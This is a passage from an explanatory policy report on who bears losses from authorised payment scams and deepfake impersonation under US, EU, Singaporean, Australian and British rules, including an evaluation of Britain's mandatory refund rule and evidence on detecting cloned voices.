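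In January 2025 Oetken sided with New York on this point and refused to dismiss the claim. He noted that Congress had written "transfer" in the exclusion, not "wire transfer", and had used the same word there for movements of money within the banks' network. Citibank cited decades of guidance from regulators, but Oetken found that much of it came too late to show what Congress meant in 1978. None of the court decisions Citibank cited had considered New York's argument.

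Citibank also argued that customers benefited when criminals moved money between a victim's accounts before wiring it out, because the victim's total wealth stayed the same. Oetken rejected this because the transfers made larger thefts possible. But he dismissed New York's claim that the EFTA required Citibank to disclose its security measures.

New York also alleged that Citibank locked victims' accounts, sent them to a branch and made them sign a notarised statement before it would investigate. The state said this gave criminals hours or days to move the money, and that Citibank used details from the statements to deny claims. No court has decided whether these allegations are true, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint must assume the facts in it are correct.

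In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, agreed to hear Citibank's appeal, and the lower court paused the case (Orrick, *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers*, 2025). The judges seemed responsive to Citibank's view at the hearing on 6 April 2026, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026), though judges' questions are only a rough guide to how they will rule. In May the law firm Cozen O'Connor expected a decision later in the year and noted that courts elsewhere disagree, with some in California applying only Article 4A (*Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies*, 2026).

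If criminals wire $50,000 out of a customer's account and the customer reports it promptly, New York's reading would limit the customer's loss to $50. Under Citibank's reading, the customer could lose the full amount if the bank had followed a reasonable security procedure. New York's reading would also require banks to investigate claims by set deadlines and give customers provisional credit in the meantime. Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* points out that banks could face triple damages if they broke the rules.

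Banks argue that wires work because they are fast and final. The American Bankers Association told the Second Circuit that something close to strict liability for large wires would lead to limits, higher fees or an end to online wires, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025). Some of this would be intended, since lower limits on first payments to new recipients would prevent some fraud. They would also inconvenience honest customers who need to move money quickly, such as home buyers.

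A win for New York would not help the mother, even if she had sent her $9,000 by wire. The case concerns transfers that criminals initiated, and hers would still count as authorised.

### Lawsuits over payments the victim made

Some victims have sued their banks for failing to stop payments that the victims made themselves. Jeffrey Maas, a 76-year-old PNC Bank customer, lost $390,000 to a scam involving gold coins and a fake antivirus bill. PNC said it had no obligation to step in. A state judge let his lawsuit proceed, but the ruling does not establish that PNC owes him anything (Place, 2026, *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?*).

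A federal judge in New York dismissed another victim's suit against Citibank in June 2026, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*. The man had accused the bank of ignoring warning signs while scammers took nearly $4 million from his family's trusts in an online romance scam.

Banks also differ in what they pay voluntarily. American Banker's *What do banks owe victims of romance scams?* describes a man who lost almost $350,000 from accounts at several banks. Some of the banks reimbursed him and others fought him in court. A victim's chance of a refund can therefore depend on which bank they use and whether they can afford a lawyer. Suing over $9,000 would probably not be worthwhile for the mother.

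State officials can bring cases that are too small for individuals to pursue. New York is suing Early Warning, the bank-owned company that runs the instant-payment service Zelle, for allegedly enabling more than $1 billion in scams. A judge refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026 (Pape, 2026, *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*). The CFPB sued over Zelle in December 2024, alleging $870 million in losses, but dropped the case a few months later after a change of leadership. If New York wins, payment networks may have to do more to prevent scams, but customers of other services would still lack a general right to a refund.

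### Should American banks pay without fault?

Consumer groups want Congress to change the EFTA. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) proposes protecting people whom criminals trick into making a transfer. It also proposes letting a bank that refunds its customer recover the money from the bank that received the transfer, which would give receiving banks a reason to check who opens their accounts.

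Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* applies the idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Consumers can avoid these losses only by being extremely careful.

Opponents reply that the bank did nothing wrong, because it carried out a valid instruction from its own customer and could not hear the phone call. They argue that making the bank pay would raise costs for every customer, including those who never fall for scams, and could lead it to drop customers who seem likely to become victims.

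The two sides partly disagree about what a bank can be expected to notice. The mother's bank could not know the voice was fake, but it could see that she was sending an unusually large sum to an account she had never paid. If it had held the payment for a few hours and told her to ring her son on his usual number, she would probably have kept her money. A bank that skips such a simple step is arguably at fault, even though it followed her instruction. Making banks liable only for skipping a specified check would partly answer the objection to liability without fault. But the mother would still bear the loss if the bank made the check and she sent the money anyway.

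Congress shows little sign of adopting either approach. Pape (2026) reports in *GOP fraud plan* that in July 2026 the Republican majority on the House Financial Services Committee backed slower access to deposited funds but declined to move authorised scam losses to banks. Slower access gives victims more time to report the fraud before a criminal can withdraw the money. This could help the mother, who discovered the fraud the same evening, if the delay applied to the kind of payment she used. But the bank would not owe her a refund if it released the money too early, so it would still have little reason to use the extra time.

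### The company clerk

The EFTA covers only consumers, so a company has to rely on Article 4A. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) summarises the test as whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. For a fraudulent wire, the test works in steps:

1. If an employee with the authority to make payments sent the order, the company bears the loss. The quality of the bank's security does not matter.
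2. If a criminal sent the order, the bank must normally refund it.
3. The bank avoids the refund if it had agreed a commercially reasonable security procedure with the company and followed it in good faith.
4. The company can still recover the money if it proves that the criminal did not get in through its own staff or systems.

The analysis of the clerk's $250,000 wire ends at step one. The bank's procedure is meant to check that the order came from the company, which it did, and nobody was required to check that the chief executive was real.

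If the criminals had instead stolen the clerk's password and sent the wire themselves, Article 4A would work much like a technology-based rule. Courts judge a bank's security procedure partly by the size and type of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures similar banks use. A bank that lags behind common practice can therefore lose its protection, which gives late adopters a reason to catch up. But if few banks use call-backs, a bank without them is less likely to lose protection.

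In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), the bank asked customers security questions on almost every payment, which gave criminals' software many chances to record the answers. A federal appeals court found the procedure commercially unreasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), Choice Escrow had turned down the bank's offer of a system that required two employees to approve each wire. Criminals stole about $440,000, and another federal appeals court left the company with the loss.

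*Choice Escrow* is a possible model for deepfake-resistant verification. A bank could offer to confirm unusual wires with a second person at the company by calling a number already on file, and a company that refused would bear the loss. This would work only if the second person checked separately, since two employees who had both joined the video call with the fake executive might both have approved the payment.

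The bank that receives the money faces little risk of liability. Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *US Appeals Court Ruling* reports that in March 2025 an appeals court ruled for a credit union that had received payments from Studco, a building-products company. A fake email had tricked Studco into sending the payments to an account it thought was a supplier's. Under Article 4A, a receiving bank can rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name does not match. A bank that never checks for mismatches therefore faces less risk of liability than one that finds them and does nothing.

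*Corporate Fraud and Institutional Liability in the Age of Deepfakes* (2026), a law firm article in the National Law Review, argues that courts have become more willing to make institutions protect customers from fraudsters. Its main example, *Yuille v. Uphold*, concerned a hacked cryptocurrency account, so the case gives little help to a company whose own clerk made the payment. Dorsht writes in *Deposit Contracts Do Heavy Lifting As Fraud Moves Upstream* that, in disputes between companies, courts increasingly find that parties further "upstream" were best placed to notice warning signs. She advises companies to tighten verification, contract terms and insurance. Contracts can settle in advance who pays, but a small company has little power to negotiate them with a large bank.

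### The European Union

European law also protects customers mainly against payments they did not authorise, but it treats carelessness differently. In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Polish woman selling something online. A criminal posing as a buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and then took about €700. Her bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

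The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it has to prove the negligence. It can withhold the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

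When the bank has to refund first and dispute later, a victim with no savings can pay the rent in the meantime, and the bank has to decide whether recovering €700 is worth a lawsuit. A grossly negligent European customer can still end up bearing the whole loss, while the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) protects a careless customer who reports the loss on time.

Neither protects the mother. The French government's information service says the ruling does not cover transfers people make themselves, for example under pressure from a fake bank adviser (reported in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, *Банк має повернути гроші жертві фішингу, навіть якщо вона сама ввела дані*, 2026).

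The planned Payment Services Regulation would close part of this gap. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on it in November 2025. A payment firm would have to refund a consumer tricked into paying by a criminal posing as that firm, provided the consumer told the firm and the police. An online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up would have to compensate payment firms for their refunds. The regulation gives firms a long transition, so the court's 2026 ruling applied the existing 2015 directive.

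A French or German mother would still bear the loss under the new rule, because the caller posed as her son and not as her bank. The company would also bear the loss from the clerk's payment, because only consumers can get the refund. The platform rule would help only if the fraud started with online content the platform could remove, such as a fake advertisement, so it would not help when the fraud started with a phone call.

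The Centre for European Reform's *Is the EU taking the right approach to APP fraud?* objects to making banks, telecoms firms and platforms share the cost. It argues that banks would over-report fraud to platforms without investigating properly, to improve their chances of passing on the loss. This is a risk where a platform's liability depends on having received a report, because banks can file reports with almost no effort. Requiring banks to include evidence, such as the advertisement and the account that received the money, would reduce that risk.

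A narrower European rule already works much like the chip-card shift. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer. A bank that skips the check must refund any money that goes to the wrong account as a result. The check would protect the mother only if the criminal gave a false name for the account. He could instead give the money mule's real name and say it belonged to his lawyer's assistant, who would collect the money.

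### Singapore

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, is the closest existing model for dividing losses by failed duties. It covers phishing in which a criminal poses as a business or public body and gets the victim to enter login details on a fake website or app. It sets duties for banks, payment firms and mobile phone operators, and a fixed order in which they pay:

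1. The bank pays the full loss if it failed in any of its duties. These include a 12-hour wait before a newly activated digital security token can be used for high-risk actions, such as adding a recipient, along with real-time alerts and a way for customers to freeze their accounts. Banks also have to monitor for rapid draining of an account.
2. If the bank met its duties, the phone operator pays if it failed in its own, such as blocking texts from unauthorised senders and filtering out known malicious links.
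3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

Suppose a criminal uses a fake banking site to steal S$20,000. He activates the victim's security token on his own phone, adds a new recipient an hour later and empties the account. The bank should have blocked new recipients for 12 hours after the activation, so it pays. If it had imposed the wait and met its other duties, the victim's claim would depend on whether the phone operator had let through a text message it should have blocked.

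This technology-based rule names several protections. The victim does not have to prove that a missing protection caused the loss. The framework has no separate schedule of fines, so the cost of a failure is the refund.

The framework does not cover the mother or the clerk, because it excludes payments that the victim authorised. It also excludes scams in which the victim gives login details directly to a caller, so it would not cover a scam in which a cloned voice obtained a passcode over the phone. The framework was already in force when the deepfake Zoom call deceived the Singapore company in March 2025, but the company had no claim under it. Since July 2025 the police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone who insists on paying a scammer. Such an order could stop the mother's payment if someone alerted the police in time, but it does not decide who bears a loss.

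### Australia

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework Act in February 2025. It defines a scam by deception and potential loss, whoever the criminal pretends to be, so impersonating a private person with a cloned voice can count. It also covers payments that the victim authorised. Of the rules described here, it comes closest to covering the mother's case.

The Act requires firms in designated industries to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams, and to have policies for doing so. The government planned to start with banks, telecoms firms and some digital platforms, including social media. The maximum penalty for the most serious breaches is the greatest of about A$50 million, three times the benefit gained, and 30 per cent of turnover during the breach. A firm can face a penalty before a particular customer proves a loss, which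 Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa identify as the advantage of fines.

Victims do not get an automatic refund. The mother would have to show, through a complaints process or in court, that a firm had failed in its duties. She might succeed if her bank ignored an unusual first payment that other banks would have held. She would probably fail against the phone company if the call came from an ordinary number, since the company could not judge whether the voice was real. If several firms had failed, they could argue over their shares while she waited, because the Act does not set an order of payment as Singapore does.

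Small businesses with fewer than 100 employees and a turnover below A$10 million can also claim, but the clerk's company, with 300 employees, is too large. The duties apply only once the government designates an industry, and detailed codes for each industry come separately. A victim therefore has to show that the duties already applied to the firm when the fraud happened.

*First they came for the bankers* (2025), an opinion piece in QLS Proctor, a magazine for Queensland lawyers, argues that "everyone pays" when firms compensate victims without having been negligent. This objection applies more strongly to a rule like Britain's than to the Australian Act, under which a firm pays only after failing in a duty. The piece also warns that lawyers who handle house purchases, where criminals often divert large payments, could be made liable next.

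The table shows how each rule would treat the mother's $9,000 transfer and the clerk's wire.

| Rule | Who bears the loss in the two cases | What makes a firm pay | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, EFTA and Regulation E | Mother | Someone else made the transfer without the customer's authority | Payments the customer made; company accounts; possibly online wires, depending on the Citibank appeal |
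| US, Article 4A | Company | A criminal sent the order, and the bank lacked a reasonable procedure or did not follow it | Orders from an employee with authority to pay |
| EU, 2015 directive | Mother and company | The customer did not authorise the payment | Payments the customer made; the bank can reclaim refunds after gross negligence |
| EU, agreed regulation | Mother and company | A criminal posed as the consumer's own payment firm | Impersonation of relatives or executives; companies |
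| Singapore, Shared Responsibility Framework | Mother and company | Phishing through a fake site, and failure in a listed duty; the bank pays before the phone operator | Payments the customer made; details given directly to a caller |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | Mother, unless a firm failed in its duties; company | Failure to take reasonable steps against scams | Larger companies; industries the government has not designated |

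## Did making British banks refund deceived customers reduce fraud?

Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into making a domestic bank transfer. Fraud on these transfers fell by about a fifth in the first year. The rule probably caused at least part of the fall, but losses grew on some payments it does not cover.

### What the rule requires

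The rule covers Faster Payments, Britain's system for near-instant transfers, and CHAPS, a same-day system for large or urgent ones. The victim must be an individual, a charity with an annual income below £1 million, or a business with fewer than ten staff, and the money must reach a British account that the victim does not control.

If the mother whose son's voice was cloned had lived in Leeds and sent the criminal £7,000, her bank would probably have had to refund her. The clerk's company would not have got a refund because, with 300 employees, it is too large to qualify.

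Frontier Economics describes how a claim proceeds:

1. The victim reports the scam to the sending provider, within 13 months of the last payment.
2. The sending provider tells the receiving provider within two hours.
3. The sending provider decides whether the claim qualifies. It normally has five business days to pay, but it can pause the clock to gather information, up to a limit of 35 business days.
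4. It refunds the victim up to £85,000 and may keep back an excess of up to £100.
5. The receiving provider pays half the cost of the refund.

Without an excess, the mother would get back £7,000 and each provider would pay £3,500. The regulator originally set the maximum refund at £415,000, FF News reported, but cut it before the rule took effect. The lower cap still covers more than 99 per cent of eligible claims in full and more than 95 per cent of the money claimed.

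A provider can refuse a refund if the customer, through gross negligence, failed to meet the "standard of caution". The standard asks customers to consider clear warnings, report a scam promptly, answer reasonable questions and let the bank tell the police. Only the first of these applies before the customer pays. Believing a cloned voice is therefore not in itself a ground for refusal, although ignoring a specific warning from the bank might be. Providers cannot apply the standard or the excess to a vulnerable customer whose circumstances made it materially harder to resist the scam.

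The rule does not cover international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or disputes with genuine sellers over goods and services. It also excludes transfers between a customer's own accounts, unless evidence shows the customer did not control the receiving account.

### The voluntary code before it

Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code that began in May 2019. By 2022 the code covered about 90 per cent of the relevant payments. In 2023 its members refunded 68 per cent of their customers' losses, while firms outside it refunded 17 per cent. The 17 per cent excludes TSB, which had its own refund guarantee.

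Under the code, the sending provider usually paid the whole refund, even if the receiving provider had opened accounts carelessly. The 2024 rule also applied to the firms that had not joined the code, and it made the receiving provider pay half.

Suppose a firm's customers lose £1 million a year to scams, and its accounts receive £5 million stolen from other firms' customers. Under the code, it would have refunded at most £1 million. Under the new rule, if all the losses qualify, it pays half of each amount, £3 million in total. A bank that had signed the code and received little stolen money could pay less than before. The rule therefore strengthened incentives most for firms that had not been refunding customers and firms with many money mules.

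### How Frontier measured the effect

The regulator commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate the rule, and Frontier published its findings in July 2026. It compared fraud between April and December 2023 with fraud in the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025. It treated the months in between as a transition because firms might have begun preparing after the regulator published the final rule in December 2023. Its main fraud figures come from 19 firms that together handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments, scaled up to the whole market. Frontier also interviewed 25 firms and other organisations.

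Frontier could not measure how much of any change the rule caused because it had no control group. The rule reached every firm at about the same time, and Frontier judged other countries too different to serve as a comparison. It instead looked at whether firms had changed their behaviour, whether fraud had fallen most where the rule changed incentives most, and whether something else could explain the results.

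Victims often take months to report a scam, so recent figures understate fraud. To make the two periods comparable, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months of paying. These made up 80 per cent of fraud by value in the 2023 period.

### How far fraud fell

Frontier Economics estimated that, after allowing for a yearly summer peak, the value of authorised fraud over Faster Payments was about 21 per cent (£73 million a year) lower after the refund rule. Fraud fell further as a share of all money sent, from £181 to £116 per £1 million.

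The number of fraudulent payments fell less, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, then rose again in the spring and summer of 2025. The increase was mostly in low-value scams, such as sales of goods that never arrive. Part of it may come from criminals asking each victim for several small payments instead of one large one.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

Fraud was already falling before the rule took effect. Losses fell markedly in the first half of 2024, according to Finextra's *APP fraud declines in H1; card not present cases up by 26%*. *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*, from the British consumer group Which?, reports that authorised fraud cases fell by 20 per cent over 2024, which UK Finance put down to better detection and more aware customers. Banks may have improved detection partly to prepare for the rule, but some of the improvement would probably have happened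 anyway.

Other measures took effect at about the same time. Later in October 2024 a new law gave firms more time to hold payments they suspected were fraudulent. More firms also had to check that the recipient's name matched the account, although the largest banks had been doing this since 2020.

The best evidence that the rule mattered is that firms with the most fraud cut it most. Before the rule, the worst firms received 25 to 40 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best. The table shows how fraud rates changed at the worst and best firms.

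| | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%, or did not fall |
| Fraud sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | Ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

This fits the incentives, but a firm that has an unusually bad year tends to improve the next year whatever the rules are. Firms outside the voluntary code also tended to have the highest fraud rates and, in some cases, less developed controls, so they had more room to improve.

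Interviews help to separate these explanations. One firm that had not signed the code said the prospect of having to refund customers had prompted a review led by its chief executive, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". The firm added fraud-detection models, began holding risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about half its forecast, even though its payments grew substantially. Banks that had signed the code more often said the rule sped up work they had already planned, particularly on money mules.

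Publishing banks' fraud figures had less effect than making banks liable for refunds. From October 2023 the regulator published how much fraud the biggest banking groups handled and how much they refunded. Firms used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but few said they had led them to invest. Frontier found no clear sign that customers left the banks that performed badly.

Frontier, the Payment Systems Regulator's consultants, concluded that the rule was a key driver of the fall in losses but could not say how much of the fall it caused. The regulator went further, writing that losses had fallen by £73 million a year "due to the policy".

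The fall in fraud received also suggests that splitting losses evenly can still give each party enough reason to act. In Britain, bearing half of the loss seems to have been enough to make the worst receiving firms reduce fraud.

### What firms bought or changed

Frontier asked 23 firms what they had done since April 2023. To stop customers sending money to criminals, 20 firms had added or improved their own systems for monitoring payments and profiling customers. About 15 had changed their warnings, and about 12 intervened more often with customers. Eight had begun to hold or pause payments that looked risky. Twelve used outside suppliers for some of their anti-fraud work, including for tools that look for signs of manipulation in how a customer uses a phone or computer.

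Some firms set up specialist teams to talk to customers during a suspected scam, which interviewees called "breaking the spell". Firms receiving the payments looked harder for mule accounts, froze suspicious money faster and rejected more applicants they considered risky.

Firms had less success recovering money. Sending providers recovered 16 per cent of the value of eligible claims. Efforts to require firms to share fraud data in real time have stalled, and small firms doubt that sharing would repay its cost. Interviewees also said that shared data becomes valuable only once most firms take part. A register of verified callers would face the same problem.

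Frontier did not count AI-enabled scams separately or measure how many firms had adopted deepfake-resistant verification, so its results cannot show whether the rule spread such checks. Most of what firms bought looks for unusual payments and accounts and does not establish who the caller was. A specialist who persuades the mother to ring her son comes closer to doing that, but a monitoring system has to flag her payment first.

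### How much victims got back

Refunds rose from 54 to 65 per cent of the value of all authorised fraud over Faster Payments, an increase worth £39 million a year to victims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) gives a higher figure of 88 per cent, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, but it counts only claims that firms accepted as eligible. Firms judged 301,500 of about 438,300 claims in that period to be eligible, so nearly a third fell outside the rule.

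A victim's chances still depend on the firm. Refund rates ranged from 48 to 94 per cent at firms that had followed the voluntary code and from 21 to 45 per cent at the others. Part of the gap comes from firms recording claims differently and from customers falling for different scams, some of which the rule excludes. But firms also apply the rule differently:

- One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that ground.
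- Firms classed between 2 and 38 per cent of claimants as vulnerable.
- Firms outside the old code deducted an excess in 93 per cent of cases, against 53 per cent for those that had followed it.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) plans to consult in December 2026 on possible guidance about the standard of caution, and to make a decision in May 2027. It is also discussing the 13-month deadline with the industry and consumer groups. Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, told Frontier that its investment-fraud clients took 18 months on average to report. These clients may be slower than most, but many victims like them would miss the deadline.

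### Where the fraud may have moved

Estimated fraud losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. The figures are estimates because UK Finance does not split international fraud between personal and business accounts. Most of the organisations Frontier interviewed thought criminals had moved at least some of their activity to payments the refund rule does not cover.

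Fraud through cryptocurrency exchanges rose more, from about £59 million to £153 million, but it is less clear that the rule caused the increase. These losses had been growing since the spring of 2023, before the regulator finalised the rule, and wider use of cryptocurrency would also have raised them. The figures are rough because Frontier scaled them up from 13 firms that handle 56 per cent of Faster Payments.

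The rule also leaves out transfers between accounts at the same bank, and Which? (2026) pointed to a sharp increase in fraudulent transfers of this kind. Criminals could exploit this gap simply by using a mule account at the victim's own bank.

### Did the benefits exceed the costs?

Firms spent about as much on refunds as before, because they refunded a larger share of a smaller amount of fraud. Their other costs rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, of which £31 million to £42 million went on detection and prevention and the rest on handling claims, disputes and reporting. Frontier based the estimate on 17 firms, which found it hard to separate the rule's costs from spending they would have made anyway.

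The table shows how Frontier's result changes as it adds less certain items. The table leaves out higher refunds because they move money from firms to victims without changing the total.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in fraud over Faster Payments | +73 |
| Firms' added costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit from measured effects** | **+17 to +29** |
| Likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
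| Rise in international scams | −39 |
| **Net benefit with these two items** | **−4 to +8** |

The extra £18 million assumes that scams reported after more than six months fell at the same rate as the others. The £39 million assumes that the rule caused the entire rise in international scams, which probably overstates its effect. Cryptocurrency fraud has no separate line because most firms had already included it in the main figures. A few had left it out, so some losses that moved to exchanges may be missing, and including them would lower the result by the same amount.

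Frontier still thinks the true result is positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule as people paid more online and criminals made more use of AI. Its estimate of £73 million assumes no growth. If fraud had kept pace with the value of payments, the rule would have prevented roughly £150 million a year. Nobody knows whether fraud would have grown that much, and the fall in early 2024 is a reason to doubt it.

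The result also leaves out victims' distress. In a survey for the regulator, 85 per cent of victims reported long-term effects. Frontier estimated that, with about 34,800 fewer scams a year, some 29,600 fewer people would suffer such effects. The financial result is so close to zero that putting even a small value on each person spared would matter.

### Who bore the cost

Yearly refund costs fell by £14 million at one firm and rose by £18 million at another. For most firms the change was less than 0.5 per cent of revenue, but three had larger increases, the highest being 2.6 per cent.

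Frontier calculated that an increase of that size would cut a typical British bank's return on equity from 12.5 to 11.7 per cent. A young payment firm with a 5 per cent profit margin would lose about half its profit. Frontier did not disclose the size of the firm with the 2.6 per cent increase, so the figure does not show that small firms fared worst. In interviews, though, firms said that refunds, fraud controls and claims handling could take a larger share of revenue at smaller and growing firms.

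There is no clear evidence so far that the rule has driven firms out of the market or kept new ones from entering. Some interviewees expected firms to stop serving risky customers, and firms already apply the extra checks mainly to international and cryptocurrency payments, suspected money mules and people who may be vulnerable. One year is too short to tell whether this leaves many honest customers without an account.

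### Did customers become careless?

Critics of the rule had warned that customers who expected a refund would take less care. Frontier found no evidence of this, but its main measure, the share of claims that firms refused because the customer lacked caution, is weak. That share was only about 3 per cent by value, and by early 2026 the share by number was down to 2 per cent. A firm can refuse on this ground only if the customer was grossly negligent, and firms told Frontier that they found the standard hard to apply even when they doubted a customer's care. There could therefore be a good deal of ordinary carelessness even though firms refuse few claims.

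Low awareness of the rule is better evidence that refunds have not led people to take more risks. In January 2025 only 24 per cent of people surveyed had heard of the rule, and only half of fraud victims asked for their money back. This evidence will weaken as awareness grows, so the first year is a poor guide to later ones.

False claims also appear to be rare. Firms refused 0.5 per cent of claims by value because they found that the customer had invented the scam. A few firms suspect that such claims have become more common but lack the evidence to refuse them.

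### UK Finance's objections

UK Finance reported that authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025, which seems to contradict the 21 per cent fall that Frontier reported. According to UK Finance (2026), most of the difference arises because Frontier dates a scam by the day the victim paid, whereas UK Finance uses the day the victim's provider closed the claim.

UK Finance counts a loss in the year it is reported, so its figures lag behind what criminals are doing. If someone put money into a fake investment in January 2024 and realised it was a fraud in the summer of 2025, UK Finance counts the loss in 2025, although the rule did not exist when the victim paid. Frontier leaves out losses reported more than six months after the payment, so its figures miss much of the investment and romance fraud that UK Finance says is increasing. UK Finance also counts business and international payments,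 which the rule does not cover.

Frontier tested this explanation by sorting its data by the date of each claim and leaving out investment scams. The trends then broadly matched UK Finance's. This supports Frontier's figures for scams that victims discover quickly, but it does not show whether the rule reduced investment fraud.

The dating problem matters less for impersonation. Someone who sends money to a caller posing as the bank or a relative often finds out within hours or days, as the mother did, so Frontier's six-month window should catch most of these cases. Losses to impersonation also fell in 2025, according to UK Finance.

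Newer figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports authorised fraud losses of £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22 per cent on a year earlier. Investment scams were the largest category, at £126.3 million. If victims take 18 months on average to report these scams, many of the claims concern payments made around the time the refund rule began, so scams that predate the rule are becoming a weaker explanation for the losses. Losses to advance fee fraud, in which victims pay upfront for something that never arrives, rose by 73 per cent.

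The regulator's data, which include only payments covered by the rule, also show some increase. Firms refunded £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. The number of claims has been fairly steady, so the average refund probably grew. The first-year fall may therefore have been partly temporary, although only figures grouped by the date of payment could confirm this.

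### Should platforms and phone companies pay?

UK Finance objects more broadly that refunds help victims without stopping criminals. Frontier's results contradict the strongest version of this objection, since the firms with the most fraud cut it sharply. But the rule gives only the firms that handle the money a reason to act. In the first half of 2026, 58 per cent of authorised fraud cases began online and 16 per cent over telecoms networks, and each channel accounted for a third of the losses.

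UK Finance wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to make high-risk advertising platforms do more to prevent fraud. It also wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and keep payments on their own sites, where criminals cannot steer buyers towards a bank transfer. It proposes that technology and telecoms companies help pay to prevent fraud.

Others share the banks' view. David Geale, who runs the Payment Systems Regulator, called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms companies, and many of the organisations Frontier interviewed said the rule put pressure on only one part of the chain. Frontier did not compare the rule with alternatives, so its results cannot show whether charging platforms would work better.

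If platforms had to contribute, their incentive to prevent fraud would depend on how their payments were calculated. A fixed contribution would raise money, but a platform would owe the same whether it removed fake advertisements or left them up. A charge that rose with the amount of fraud starting on each platform would give it a reason to remove them. Such a charge would require reliable data on where scams begin, and that data now comes mostly from banks and their customers. The regulator planned to publish figures for 2024 and 2025 on the platforms that criminals use most, and to consult on collecting them every year.

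## Which verification methods could a liability rule require?

For a liability rule to name a protection against AI-enabled impersonation, as the card networks named the chip, the protection has to pass four tests, which cover what it proves, whether a synthetic voice or face can defeat it, whether records show afterwards who used it, and whether a standard and certification exist for it.

Some methods assess whether a voice or face seems real. Others check for something a recording cannot supply, such as possession of a secret key or access to a phone number already on file.

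### Can people hear the difference?

The cheapest protection would be for people to notice fake voices themselves. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 native English speakers in the United States to listen to 20 clips and mark any part that sounded artificial. Five clips were genuine, five were wholly synthetic and ten mixed the two. The listeners marked only 8.3 per cent of the wholly synthetic speech. They marked 29.3 per cent of the synthetic speech in the mixed clips, perhaps because they could compare it with the real voice.

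These conditions were easier than those of a scam call, because the participants knew that some of the speech might be fake, could replay each clip as often as they liked and had nobody pressing them for money. They were more confident than their accuracy justified. Randomly labelling some clips as coming from a verified source made no reliable difference.

The speakers were strangers, so the study did not test how well a mother would recognise her son. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) reports an experiment in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised AI voices as artificial about 60 per cent of the time. That is better than the result in the marking task, but judging a whole clip is easier than finding its fake parts. Both experiments weaken any claim that customers were careless if they believed a cloned voice.

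### Can software hear it?

Deepfake detectors learn to separate real from synthetic speech by training on examples of both. Researchers often rate them by their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags.

Phone networks compress speech, which removes some of the traces that detectors look for. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, measured the effect on a simple detector that used 36 voice features. Its equal error rate rose from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent when the compression differed from its training data. A version with only four features was steadier, but its error rate was higher to begin with, rising from 17.0 to 22.9 per cent.

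Suppose a bank's call centre takes 100,000 calls a month, 20 of them from criminals using cloned voices. A detector with an error rate of 23.5 per cent would catch about 15 of the criminals and flag about 23,500 honest customers. Even with an error rate of 1 per cent, it would catch about 20 criminals and flag about 1,000 honest customers, or 50 for each criminal.

Neural detectors are more accurate in the laboratory, but they also struggle with ordinary audio. *SENTRY* (2026) cites earlier research in which errors grew by up to ten times on real-world recordings. Some newer services compress speech with neural networks, and *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that this harms detection more severely. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that errors rise as the compression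 gets heavier. Some compression methods made real speech harder to recognise as real, while another mainly made fakes harder to detect. Kim and colleagues also adjusted a compression method to keep more of the evidence at the same data rate, and several detectors improved. Phone companies could eventually adopt something similar, but many firms would have to agree on it.

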